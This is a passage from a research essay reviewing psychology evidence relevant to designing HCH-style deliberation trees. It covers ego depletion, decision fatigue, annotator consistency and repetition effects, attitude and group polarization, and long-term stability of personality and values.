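Supporters had already been moving towards longer tasks. *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024), a review from their side, recommends longer and stronger tasks and says that people conserve their willpower rather than run out of it. After the 2025 result, Baumeister declared that the case should be settled. He now describes ego depletion as a kind of fatigue and accepts that a good incentive can restore a depleted person's performance.

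In *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, Inzlicht also finds the new result convincing. He is a psychologist who has worked with Dang and has long criticized the theory. But he thinks Dang's team has found ordinary mental fatigue, which makes people less willing to exert themselves rather than unable to. The original theory made the more surprising claim that a few minutes of self-control could drain a special resource. Inzlicht says the new study doesn't support the vast majority of the more than 1,000 earlier studies, and that researchers would have to retest their claims with longer tasks.

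Inzlicht's position is stronger. The two sides now agree that long, demanding work can impair later self-control and that motivation can offset this. Explaining these effects does not require a separate supply of willpower, and the short experiments that were supposed to reveal one have failed to do so even under the best conditions.

### Parole judges before lunch

Decision fatigue is the claim that making many decisions lowers the quality of later ones. Inzlicht calls it ego depletion under another name. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) provides the most famous evidence. It examined 1,112 rulings by eight experienced Israeli judges on two parole boards. The judges heard 14 to 35 cases a day, about six minutes each, and two meal breaks divided the day into three sessions.

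Prisoners won about 65 percent of the cases at the start of a session and almost none at the end. After a meal, the rate returned to about 65 percent. Danziger and colleagues suggested that tired judges default to the easy decision, which is to leave the prisoner where he is. When the researchers considered elapsed time and the number of cases together, only the number of cases predicted the rulings. This hints that making decisions, rather than time spent working, causes the change, but the two measures rose together so closely that their effects are hard to separate.

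This interpretation depends on the order of cases being unrelated to their merits. Danziger and colleagues argued that the order usually depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, and that judges chose their breaks without knowing what the next case would be. Neither the severity of the crimes nor the prisoners' records varied within sessions in a way that could explain the fall. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected later in 2011 that the boards tried to finish one prison's cases before a break, and that prisoners without lawyers usually went last and lost more often. Danziger and colleagues replied that the effect persisted when they took this into account.

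Another problem is that favourable rulings took longer than unfavourable ones, at an average of 7.4 minutes against 5.2. *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) used simulations to show that the original analysis overestimates the effect. Suppose, for example, that a session lasts exactly an hour and that every ruling takes the average time for its kind. Eleven cases fit into the hour only if the judge grants at most one of the requests. An eleventh case would therefore occur only in sessions made up almost entirely of refusals, even if the judge's leniency never changed.

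Danziger and colleagues acknowledged that their graph makes the drop look steeper. It covers 95 percent of the cases in each session. With only the first 80 percent, the drop is about 45 percentage points, which is still far larger than any effect in the laboratory experiments. Later research on judges has had mixed results, and an unpublished follow-up found a similar but weaker pattern. The judges may have become somewhat harsher as they worked, but the fall to zero does not reliably show how much.

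### Nurses at the end of a shift

Baumeister and Inzlicht both also cite the finding that doctors prescribe more unnecessary antibiotics later in the day. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* describes the usual explanation, that writing a prescription is easier than persuading the patient to go without. But patients who come late in the day may differ from those who come early.

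Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, avoided this problem. They studied 174 nurses on a Swedish telephone advice line, in a data set of 231,076 calls, and planned their analysis before they had access to it. On each call, a nurse rates how urgently the patient needs to be seen. Between about 1 p.m. and 5 p.m., some nurses were finishing a morning shift while others had just started, and callers reached them in practically random order. The morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, compared with 0.6 hours and four calls for the afternoon nurses.

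If tired nurses took mental shortcuts, they should have given their own most common rating for each type of complaint more often, or rated calls as more urgent to be safe. The morning nurses had 7 percent higher odds of giving their usual rating, a difference that chance could easily explain. They rated calls as slightly more urgent, with a *d* of 0.05 and a 95 percent interval from just below zero to 0.10. The slight difference between nurses about to take a break and those just back from one was in the opposite direction from the prediction.

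In the raw data, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to about 15 percent of calls at 8 a.m., 19 percent at 6 p.m. and 21 percent at midnight. Andersson and colleagues think this rise probably reflects the kinds of calls that come in at different hours, for example when local clinics are closed. A researcher using only the raw data could easily have published it as decision fatigue.

They also report that in every main test the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect. This figure overstates their case because the alternative they compared with "no effect" allowed for absurdly large effects, including changes bigger than the whole five-point scale. The interval is a better guide, and it rules out a large increase in urgency ratings but not a very small one.

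The nurses' ratings stayed stable, but in the experiment by Wiehler and colleagues, six hours of hard mental work changed people's choices about money. The nurses had a lunch break and shorter rests, real patients to care about, and software to guide their questions. Any of these might have protected them. Andersson and colleagues also did not check whether the nurses' ratings of calls were right, so they could have missed a decline in accuracy that left the average rating unchanged.

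### What a designer may assume

A designer does not need to limit how many decisions a copy makes. The replications suggest that a few minutes of hard choices barely affect the next task, and trained people can make judgments for most of a working day without taking noticeably more shortcuts. The designer should still plan for mental fatigue after half an hour or more of intense, unbroken effort. Suppose 90 percent of rested people met some standard for checking arguments. If the effect that Dang and colleagues found in 2025 applied to that task, about 83 percent of tired people would meet the standard. No one has shown that the effect does apply, and the nurses had breaks and guidance that a copy facing an unfamiliar moral question might lack.

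Even a small effect could matter in HCH, because it would push every copy towards the easy answer, so a majority vote would not correct it. A designer could measure the effect before relying on the tree by adapting the comparison between the two shifts of nurses. Volunteers standing in for the copies would answer the same questions, in random order, at either the start or the end of a two-hour session. If the late answers were worse or leaned towards one side, the designer could shorten the session or add breaks and run the comparison again.

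## How judgment quality changes when the same task is repeated thousands of times

Annotators label data for training or testing AI systems, for example by marking which comments are hateful. Crowdworkers do similar small jobs for low pay through online marketplaces. Both answer short questions over and over with little context, so they are the closest real equivalent to the nodes of an HCH tree. Some have done the same job for months, far longer than any laboratory experiment on mental fatigue has lasted.

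### Months of describing pictures

Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, studied crowdworkers who helped build a large collection of labelled images. Some wrote short descriptions of parts of a picture. Others wrote questions and answers about pictures, or checked whether those answers were right. Over nine months, 2,674 people wrote more than five million descriptions. The busiest 1 percent each worked about 45 eight-hour days, which at the average rate comes to about 48,000 descriptions per person.

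Hata and colleagues had expected fatigue to greatly reduce quality. They followed everyone who completed at least 100 tasks, which took five to seven hours in total, and compared each person's work at the start with their work at the end.

| Job | People | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing pictures | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
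| Checking answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Individuals changed by about three percentage points on average, some for the better and some for the worse.

The work did change in other ways. Checkers' time per item fell by about 25 percent, from 4.5 seconds to under 3.4. Descriptions became slightly more alike, with the share of unique two-word sequences falling from 82.4 to 78.4 percent. About 7 percent of the people describing pictures and 2 percent of those writing questions satisficed, doing just enough to get the work accepted by writing stock phrases that suited almost any picture.

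Those stock phrases counted as accurate because a description passed if most of the other workers who checked it thought it was true. "The sky is blue" would pass for thousands of photographs. A worker could therefore put less and less thought into the job without lowering their score, just as an HCH node could return a bland answer that the node above accepts. But careless mistakes, which the measure would have caught, hardly increased.

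Workers' early results predicted their later ones well. Among question writers who completed at least 200 tasks, average accuracy on the first five predicted accuracy on the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 points when everyone was assumed to do as well as the average worker. A designer choosing whose mind to copy could learn a lot from a short trial, at least if the real questions were as small and clear as the trial ones. Hata and colleagues did not study complex tasks or anyone who worked for several years.

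### Tiredness, boredom, pay and dropout

If repeated work seems to get worse, the workers may be tired. Hata's workers could stop whenever they liked, which may be why their accuracy held up. *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024) reports that people began to show signs of fatigue after about an hour of labelling. A copy with a two-hour limit would reach that point halfway through.

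Bored workers need different work rather than rest. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) cites earlier research in which people who gave the same label repeatedly became tired, distracted and frustrated, and were then more likely to mislabel an item that needed a different one. Shuffling the items helps break up runs of the same label.

Workers may also learn how little they can do and still get paid. Hata and colleagues tested this with 1,134 people who checked descriptions of pictures. The researchers mixed in questions with known answers and rejected work from people who scored too low on them. The pass mark was 96 percent for some workers and 70 percent for others, and half of the workers could see their score. Average scores were between 93 and 95 percent in all four groups, so the lower pass mark did not make workers noticeably less accurate. But the test questions,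 such as whether a picture of a woman in a white dress showed a tall sailboat, were so easy that getting them wrong on purpose would have saved almost no effort.

Today a worker can do even less by giving the job to a language model. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers about collecting written answers from crowdworkers, and 44 percent had seen signs of language-model use in their data. The survey does not measure how many workers do this, but it means that steady quality in recent data may no longer be evidence of steady human attention. A node can take a similar shortcut by passing its whole question to another copy and returning the reply.

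Finally, average accuracy can change because people leave. Suppose half of a workforce gets 95 percent of items right and the other half gets 85 percent. If the better half leaves, the average falls from 90 to 85 percent although nobody's work has changed. If the weaker half leaves, the average rises to 95 percent, which could hide a decline among those who stay. In Hata's experiment, 267 workers had the strict pass mark and could see their score, and 200 of them stopped working once they fell below the mark.

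Hata and colleagues avoided this problem in their main results by comparing the same people at the start and end. But people who choose to do 100 tasks probably tolerate repetition better than most. Someone who had to deliberate for a century might not tolerate it as well, and could quit only by submitting an answer early.

### A decline with an unclear cause

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports a much steeper decline. Three students labelled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, mostly as positive, negative or neutral. Their agreement with each other, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. They also sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under 9, and gave longer runs of the same label. Survey researchers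 call the extreme form of this, giving the same answer all the way down a list, straight-lining.

Neither the increase in speed nor the longer runs of identical labels explains the decline well. The biggest increase in speed came while agreement was still high. The average run grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels to 1.7–1.9, but correct labels on randomly ordered tweets would have produced runs of about 1.6, given the overall mix of labels. A slightly different mix in the later batches could account for some of the growth.

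Agreement depended most on how far apart in time the students labelled a tweet. It was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute of each other, and 0.65 when they labelled it more than a day apart. The later batches took more days, which Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest was due to tests and deadlines. They say the students worked independently, but 0.98 is surprisingly high for tweets that often use indirect or ironic language, and students who label the same tweet within a minute of each other may well be sitting together and talking. If so, agreement may have fallen because they stopped working side by side, even if each student's judgment stayed the same.

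### When the material does the harm

Content moderators repeatedly review social media posts, including ones that show beheadings and child abuse. What they see seems to harm them more than the repetition does. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) notes that moderators have reported anxiety, depression and symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

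*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* compares moderators by how often they saw material they found distressing. Those who saw it daily had more psychological distress and more secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering. Their distress scores were 4.49 points higher than those of moderators who saw it weekly or monthly and 4.68 points higher than those of moderators who saw it less often, so the two less exposed groups had almost the same scores. Perhaps people can recover from occasional exposure but not from daily exposure. The survey can't confirm this, because moderators who are already distressed may also find more of the material distressing.

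The routine may do some harm too. *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* cites research that attributes burnout among moderators to the factory-like nature of the job. *When Testing AI Tests Us* raises similar concerns about red-teamers, who try to make AI models produce harmful output, record the results and start again.

A person who spent a century thinking about how to reduce suffering might have to study a great deal of it. Using fresh copies of the person would keep that exposure from building up, but the designer would be showing each copy the material for the first time.

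### How often people agree with themselves

Accuracy is hard to measure when nobody knows the right answer, as with most moral questions. Researchers can instead ask people the same question twice and measure self-agreement, which is how often the two answers match.

Some matches happen by chance. Cohen's kappa, written *κ*, corrects for this:

*κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>)*

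Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed share of matches, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share to expect by chance from how often the person uses each label. Suppose that someone labels 100 posts and calls 50 of them hateful. Two weeks later they again call 50 hateful, and 75 posts get the same label as before. If they had labelled at random, about 50 would have matched, so

*κ = (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5.*

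A kappa of 0.5 means that a person's consistency is halfway between chance and perfect. Kappa can mislead when one label is rare. If a person labeled the same 100 posts twice, calling none hateful the first time and one hateful the second time, 99 labels would match. Chance alone would also produce 99 matches, so kappa would be 0. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) gives the same example for two annotators.

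In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) asked 22 people to judge whether posts were hateful, then asked them again at least two weeks later. People's agreement with their own earlier judgments had a kappa of 0.49. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 crowdworkers on four kinds of question about language, using items that earlier annotators had disagreed about. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose which of two AI replies they preferred, then chose again three days later. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes one expert who marked up the grammar of medieval Latin documents that kept repeating the same phrases.

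| Judgment | People | Time between answers | Same answer both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a post is hateful | 22 | At least 2 weeks | 74.5% |
| Disputed items in four language tasks | 16 | 2 weeks | 74.2% |
| Which AI reply is better | 10 | 3 days | 68.0% |
| Grammar of stock Latin phrases | 1 | Weeks or months | Over 99% |

People answer easy questions with clear rules very consistently, but when a question calls for personal judgment, they may change their answer about a quarter of the time or more.

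*Consistency is Key* cites two earlier studies in which people agreed with their own earlier answers less as the time between answers grew. The second answers were not necessarily worse. Someone who hears the same question again after five minutes can repeat the answer they remember, so the drop in agreement could be partly due to forgetting.

A person's standards can also change from one day to the next. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people judged whether passages from research papers were annoying. One of them found 5.6 percent of the recent passages annoying in the first batch and 10.0 percent in the second, which they labelled on a different day. Within each batch, the rate stayed flat. Every copy in a tree would have the standards the person had on the day of the scan.

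### Judging what AI systems write

Many AI companies train their models on people's ratings of the models' replies, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined cases in which one person rated almost the same exchange twice on a 100-point scale. In 20 percent of the 683 pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

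People probably don't have firm opinions about greetings, but they were also inconsistent about serious matters. In another dataset, one person rated the harmfulness of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor as 100 and that of a differently worded request for the same thing as 0. Carelessness could explain some of this, but the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often have no opinion until someone asks, and then form one from whatever the question brings to mind.

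Other raters have been steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people compared pairs of AI responses, then rated the same pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. Their ratings moved by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average on a five-point scale. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that people were less consistent when they had only slightly preferred one reply.

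Much of this inconsistency would remain after a reset because repetition did not cause it. Two fresh copies could give different answers to the same moral question if the nodes above them worded it differently.

### Remembering the previous items

Annotators judge each item partly by comparison with the ones before it. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) found that a machine translation scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a good translation than after a bad one. Averaging the scores of 15 people reduced the difference only to 0.12, because they had all seen the translations in the same order. In two tasks with yes-or-no answers, people tended instead to give the opposite of their previous answer.

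Practice helped the better workers, for whom the influence of the previous translation fell by about two-thirds between the first and last thirds of a 100-item job. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) found a similar benefit in an experiment where 240 workers each scored five items. Early in the series, they gave good and bad items similar scores, perhaps because they were saving the extreme scores for later. By the end, they had a better sense of the range and told the items apart more accurately.

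A reset copy remembers nothing of the previous thousand items, unlike an annotator who worked through them. It therefore starts without the boredom, shortcuts and skewed comparisons those items might have left behind, but also without the practice, so it judges its first item as a beginner would. If the original person practised before the scan, every copy would have a feel for the range of answers, along with any bad habits the person had picked up.

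## How thinking alone can push opinions to extremes

A reset removes whatever a copy picked up from earlier questions, but the copy still spends its two hours thinking about a single question. Since the 1970s, psychologists have reported that thinking about something for a few minutes, without learning anything new about it, can make a person's opinion more extreme in the direction it already leaned. They call this shift attitude polarization, and they call it the mere-thought effect when thinking alone causes it.

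Idealized deliberation relies on the assumption that more thought brings a person closer to the right answer. But if thought simply strengthens the view they began with, their conclusion after a century will depend partly on which way they leaned at the start. The problem is that an opinion can grow stronger without the person finding better reasons for it. Extreme opinions aren't necessarily wrong, since most people are rightly very strongly against torture.

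### Ninety seconds of thought

The psychologist Abraham Tesser ran many of the early experiments. In *Thought and Number of Cognitions as Determinants of Attitude Change*, Tesser and Cowan (1975) had 64 students rate invented people, each described by four or eight adjectives, on a scale from −7 (dislike strongly) to +7 (like strongly). For each student, the researchers then picked four people the student had rated 3 or 4 points from neutral. They showed the student each description again, then took it away. For the next 90 seconds, half the students thought about the person, while the other half answered general-knowledge questions. All the students then rated the person again.

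The students' second rating was more extreme in 52 percent of cases after thinking (about 67 of 128 ratings) and in 39 percent after the distraction (about 50 of 128). The average shift was small. Ratings became about 0.2 points more extreme after thinking and about 0.2 points less extreme after the distraction.

Longer thought had a larger effect. In another 1975 experiment, Tesser and Conlee asked people to think about issues such as whether to legalize prostitution. About 35 percent of people had become more extreme in their opinions after 30 seconds, and 60 percent had after three minutes.

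The exact figures are not very reliable. The difference between 52 and 39 percent is barely statistically significant. Tesser and Cowan also chose to count how often ratings became more extreme, rather than measure how far they moved, after finding in preliminary analyses that the count was more sensitive. Choosing a measure this way makes a chance result more likely, which was also a problem in research on ego depletion. But several other experiments from the period found the same pattern.

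### Why thinking might strengthen an opinion

Tesser's explanation relies on schemas, the mental structures that organize what a person knows about a subject. Gladding (2008), in *Structure on Attitude Polarization*, describes three ways a schema can make beliefs more consistent. Suppose someone slightly dislikes a new colleague who is quiet. They may form a new belief that fits the dislike, for example that the colleague is unhelpful. They may also reinterpret the quietness as coldness, or discount an occasion when the colleague stayed late to help. Each step makes the dislike seem better supported, although the person has observed nothing new.

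Tesser and Cowan predicted that thinking would have a larger effect when a description had four adjectives than when it had eight, because a shorter description leaves more gaps to fill. It did, and with eight adjectives thinking and distraction had virtually the same effect. However, when students wrote down their thoughts, those who had been thinking did not list more thoughts that fitted their opinion than those who had been distracted. Tesser and Cowan argued that the list was a poor measure, because students had unlimited time to write it and some said that writing it changed their feelings. An earlier experiment had found more such thoughts, so the gap-filling explanation is plausible but not firmly established.

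Gladding also cites evidence that opinions polarize more when people have a richer schema, meaning a more developed way of thinking about the subject. If both findings hold, the effect should be strongest in people with a rich schema but few facts about the particular case, such as a moral philosopher answering an unfamiliar question without a library.

### When the effect weakens or reverses

Keeping the object in view can limit polarization. When Tesser asked people to think about paintings, their opinions polarized less if the pictures stayed in the room, though only women showed this difference. Checking where their beliefs come from can also help people. In an experiment on public speaking, people who had to explain their fears were less afraid when they gave a speech than people who had only thought about the speech.

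The effect can also reverse if people think for too long. Tormala, Leone and Clarkson (2011), in *A self-validation perspective on the mere thought effect*, attribute this to changes in people's confidence in their thoughts. At first, thoughts that support the opinion come easily. Later, people struggle to find more, which makes them less sure of the thoughts they already have. In this line of research, opinions polarized more after three minutes of thought than after one, but were less extreme after five.

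In 2013, however, Clarkson, Valente and colleagues found that people who are afraid of being wrong reflected more on thoughts that went against their opinion. Their confidence in those thoughts helped determine whether they accepted or rejected them. A designer might therefore prefer to copy someone who worries about mistakes, although that worry could also make the person miserable over a century of thinking.

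Thought can also move an opinion towards what a person would like to believe. Vaughan-Johnston, Fabrigar and colleagues (2022), in *Desired attitudes guide actual attitude change*, asked students to read an interview with a politician and list three good and three bad things about her. The students then learned whether she shared their politics, and rated both how much they liked her and how much they wanted to like her. They then reread their own lists and rated her again. Across five data sets, opinions tended to move towards the ones people wanted to hold, even though they received no new information between the two ratings. The analysis accounted for the immediate effect of learning her politics, but a delayed reaction to that news could explain part of the shift.

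### Reading evidence with an opinion already formed

A deliberator with a library would have evidence to consider as well as their own thoughts. In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) tested how people respond to mixed evidence. They selected 48 Stanford students, half of them firmly for capital punishment and half firmly against. Every student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it does not. The students saw each study's result first, then its details and criticisms of it. At both stages, they rated how far their opinions had moved on a scale from −8 to 8.

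Students on each side of the capital punishment debate thought the study that supported their view was better conducted, supporters by 3.1 points and opponents by 1.8. Lord and colleagues called this tendency to accept evidence that suits us and look for faults in the rest biased assimilation. After reading both studies in full, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of capital punishment, and opponents 1.7 points further against it.

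| What the students had read | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Result: the death penalty deters | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| The same study with details and criticism | +0.8 | −0.9 |
| Result: it does not deter | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| The same study with details and criticism | +0.7 | −0.8 |

When students had read only a study's result, both supporters and opponents of capital punishment said they had moved towards the position it supported. After reading the study's details, each side reported moving towards its own view, whichever position the study supported. The same tendency could make someone with unlimited time to examine every argument more extreme.

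### Reported change and measured change

Lord and colleagues had asked students how much their opinions had changed, but had not compared their opinions before and after. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, did both. People again reported that their views on capital punishment had become more extreme, but comparing their views before and after showed no polarization. On affirmative action, people did not even report that their views had become more extreme.

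Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the original procedure with 118 people. Supporters and opponents again reported moving apart, even more than in 1979. But they did not report moving in the same direction after reading only the results, so that part of the 1979 findings may have been a fluke. Guess and Coppock also note that no replication that measured opinions before and after had found polarization.

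Guess and Coppock point out that the original study also lacked a control group, because all the students read the same mixture of evidence. They instead randomly varied how much evidence people received for each side. In this experiment and in their others on gun control and the minimum wage, people generally moved towards the evidence, if they moved at all. Even people with extreme views on the minimum wage changed the amount they preferred by about a dollar in the direction argued by the videos they watched. These are averages, so a few individuals could still have moved the other way.

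Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, tested whether people resist counterarguments on issues that matter deeply to them. They asked participants which issues they cared about most and used the language model GPT-3 to write arguments against their positions. Calm arguments did not polarize participants and sometimes moderated their views. Only harsh, insulting attacks made their views more extreme. A copy that gets its counterarguments from a library of politely written ones is therefore unlikely to be polarized by them.

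Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao suggested in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) that some apparent polarization is just people with no clear opinion forming a moderate one. They found that shifts from a moderate to an extreme view were infrequent. They also found signs that thinking about the topic, rather than the new evidence, changes opinions in such experiments, which would fit Tesser's explanation. New facts usually move people toward the view those facts support, so thinking for a long time without new facts is the greater risk.

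Given the gap between reported and measured change, a person who reflects for years may misjudge how far their views have moved. They should write down their opinions at the start and compare them with their later ones.

### Why some groups polarize and others moderate

In a typical group polarization experiment, people first privately record a choice, such as how much risk a chess player should take. They then discuss it until the group agrees, and choose again in private. Most groups end up further in the direction their members already leaned. On subjects where society values caution, such as marriage, groups can become more cautious.

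There are two main explanations. One is that a group leaning one way produces more arguments for that side, and each member hears some of them for the first time. The other is that people learn what the rest of the group approves of and adjust their views to match. Both have support, though researchers have tended to favour the first.

Repeating an opinion can also make it more extreme. Downing, Judd and Brauer (1992) suspected that people who keep encountering something silently repeat their judgment of it, and that this makes the judgment more extreme. Brauer et al. (1995) found that repeatedly stating one's own view accounts for part of group polarization, especially when members repeat and endorse each other's arguments.

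Deliberative polls, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, do not usually polarize opinion. The organizers recruit a random sample of the public and give them balanced briefing materials. Participants discuss the issues in small groups with trained moderators and question experts who disagree with each other. They fill in private questionnaires before and after, and no group has to reach a verdict. *Deliberative Distortions?* examines 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue from 21 of these polls. There was no routine or strong polarization, and the slight tendency was towards the middle.

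Individual polls have found large changes. In 2019, America in One Room brought together more than 500 registered voters for a long weekend. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants return home before they could apply to come legally fell from 79 to 40 percent.

Deliberative polls differ from ordinary discussions in several ways, so these results don't show which difference matters most. In 2017, Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund helped to separate the differences by studying groups whose members already agreed. The groups became more extreme when they talked freely, but not when a facilitator asked for reasons and enforced rules of respectful discussion. So with good rules, a group may not need a mix of opinions to avoid polarizing.

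### Consulting only oneself

The copies in an HCH tree start with the same beliefs and know the same arguments, so none of them can offer an argument drawn from experience the person has not had. They can still remind each other of arguments that the person knows but has not thought of that day.

Suppose the person knows ten arguments about a question, seven for one side and three against. If a copy recalls three at random, the side with seven will lead by 1.2 arguments on average. If several copies pool what they recall until they have all ten, the lead becomes four. The proportion is the same on average, but someone who judges by how many more arguments one side has will now hold a stronger opinion. The opinion will become stronger still if the person counts the same argument again each time a different copy mentions it.

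Agreement among copies can mislead in a similar way. If ten independent judges are each right 70 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question, and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds that a unanimous answer is right are about 4,800 to one. If the judges are instead copies that always give the same answer, the odds are only seven to three. A person who treated the copies as independent would become far too confident. Even someone who knew better might be reassured by reading their own reasoning from ten different nodes.

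A designer could borrow some features of deliberative polls. The designer could give each copy balanced source material, record its answer before it sees the other copies' answers, and tell some copies to argue for the side they reject. In experiments, people who argue against their own position usually moderate their views. But the copies would all have the same sense of which arguments are plausible, and real opponents might not share it.

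### From minutes to centuries

The mere-thought experiments lasted for minutes. Two hours is 24 times as long as the five-minute condition, and a century is more than ten million times as long. The results can't be extrapolated linearly, because polarization had already begun to reverse by five minutes. Over longer periods, a person might keep moving back towards the middle, settle at a new level, or polarize a little each time they returned to the question.

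To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to think about the same question for minutes, hours or weeks, and measure their opinions before, after and several months later. Some participants would need access to new facts, and others would need to work only from their own earlier notes, the closest available substitute for consulting copies. Some questions should have known answers, so that researchers could tell whether people who became more certain also became more accurate. Even then, the results would cover only weeks of thought about particular questions, and a century of reflection could also change what the person cares about.

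## How values change over years, and when change counts as error

Thinking about a question can change someone's opinion within minutes, and deliberating for decades may also change what they care about. Psychologists have followed some people for most of their lives to see how much they change. Most of these studies measure personality traits, such as how sociable or conscientious someone is, and few measure values. They show how much people tend to change, but not whether the changes made them wiser.

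### From age 16 to age 66

The usual measure of stability is the retest correlation. Researchers score a group of people on a trait, score them again years later, and calculate how well the first scores predict the second. A correlation of 1 means everyone has kept their place relative to the others, and 0 means the first scores don't help predict the second. The correlation doesn't capture changes that everyone shares. If the whole group became kinder by the same amount, it would still be 1.

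In *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six*, Damian, Spengler and colleagues (2019) studied 1,795 Americans who rated themselves on ten traits in high school and again 50 years later. The average correlation between the two ratings of a trait was 0.23, or 0.31 after correction for random error in the questionnaires. If scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.31 means that the higher scorer of two random teenagers has about a 60 percent chance of still being higher at 66, compared with 50 percent if the two ratings were unrelated.

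Average scores also changed, by a little over half a standard deviation. People in their sixties rated themselves as calmer, tidier and more considerate than they had as teenagers. Damian and colleagues also counted how many people had changed by more than measurement error could easily explain. About 40 percent had changed that much on a typical trait, 98 percent on at least one trait, and only 0.2 percent on all ten.

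Harris, Brett and colleagues (2016), in *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, found even less stability. Teachers in Scotland had rated 1,208 children on six characteristics, such as perseverance. Sixty-three years later, 174 of them rated themselves and asked someone who knew them well to rate them too. The later ratings of each characteristic had no significant positive correlation with the teachers' ratings. Using a more complex model that allowed for raters' biases, the researchers found weak stability in how steady people's moods were (0.26) and perhaps in conscientiousness (0.22).

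Damian and colleagues object that different people did the rating at the two ages. Even at the same age, 77, people's ratings of themselves correlated at only 0.26 to 0.48 with ratings by someone who knew them. If the teachers' judgments were about as accurate, a true stability of 0.31 would have appeared as a correlation of about 0.11, below the roughly 0.15 needed for significance with so few people. The Scottish results are therefore compatible with the American ones.

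### The thinner evidence on values

The meta-analysis *Personality Stability and Change* uses retest data on traits from 178,503 people. Long-term data on values are scarcer. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* reports that only a handful of studies have followed adults' values over time, mostly for three years or less. Most other evidence compares people of different ages at a single point in time. If older people care more about tradition, they may have changed as they aged, or they may have grown up in a more traditional time.

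The two longest panels, both in Germany, lasted 18 and 26 years. Both used psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values, which sets openness to change against conservation, and concern for others against personal success and power. According to *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, the 18-year panel consisted of highly educated peace activists and sympathizers, who may not be typical.

Values change in adulthood. According to Replicability-Index's *Personality over time* (2021), a blog post on survey data, retest correlations for values are always lower after 20 years than after one year. Some people become more religious, for example, and others less. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, a 12-year panel study, describes values as relatively stable after childhood and lists three causes of change that Schwartz proposed: events such as wars and economic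 crises, physical decline, and personal milestones such as marriage or retirement.

A person deliberating in a simulated workshop could avoid most of these causes, which is a reason to expect less change. But they would also be exposed to influences that no panel study has covered, such as unlimited computing power and the company of their own copies.

### Wandering away or being pulled back

Suppose that a person's position on some value moves by a small random step each year, and that the steps are independent. Some steps cancel others, so the expected squared distance from the start grows in proportion to time:

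*expected squared distance = s² × t*

Here *s* is the typical size of a yearly step and *t* is the number of years. With steps of 0.1 standard deviations, the typical distance is 1 standard deviation after 100 years and 10 after 10,000. Almost nobody alive is 10 standard deviations from the average on anything.

If something also pulls the person 2 percent of the way back to their starting point each year, the squared distance levels off at *s² / (1 − 0.98²)*. The typical distance is then about 0.5 standard deviations after a century and stays there.

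The trait data look more like the model with a pull. If people's traits had wandered freely from age 16, a retest correlation of 0.31 would require scores at 66 to be about 3.2 times as spread out as at 16. In the data from Damian and colleagues, they were between 1.0 and 1.4 times as spread out, depending on the trait. This is not conclusive, because the questionnaire had minimum and maximum scores and could not have recorded a very wide spread.

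How much of a person's early character lasts also depends on whether people are pulled towards their own set points or towards the same human average. If each person has their own set point, their early character always leaves a trace, and retest correlations would level off above zero. If everyone returns to the same average, those correlations would fall to zero. A person would stay recognizably human but eventually resemble their younger self no more than they resemble a stranger.

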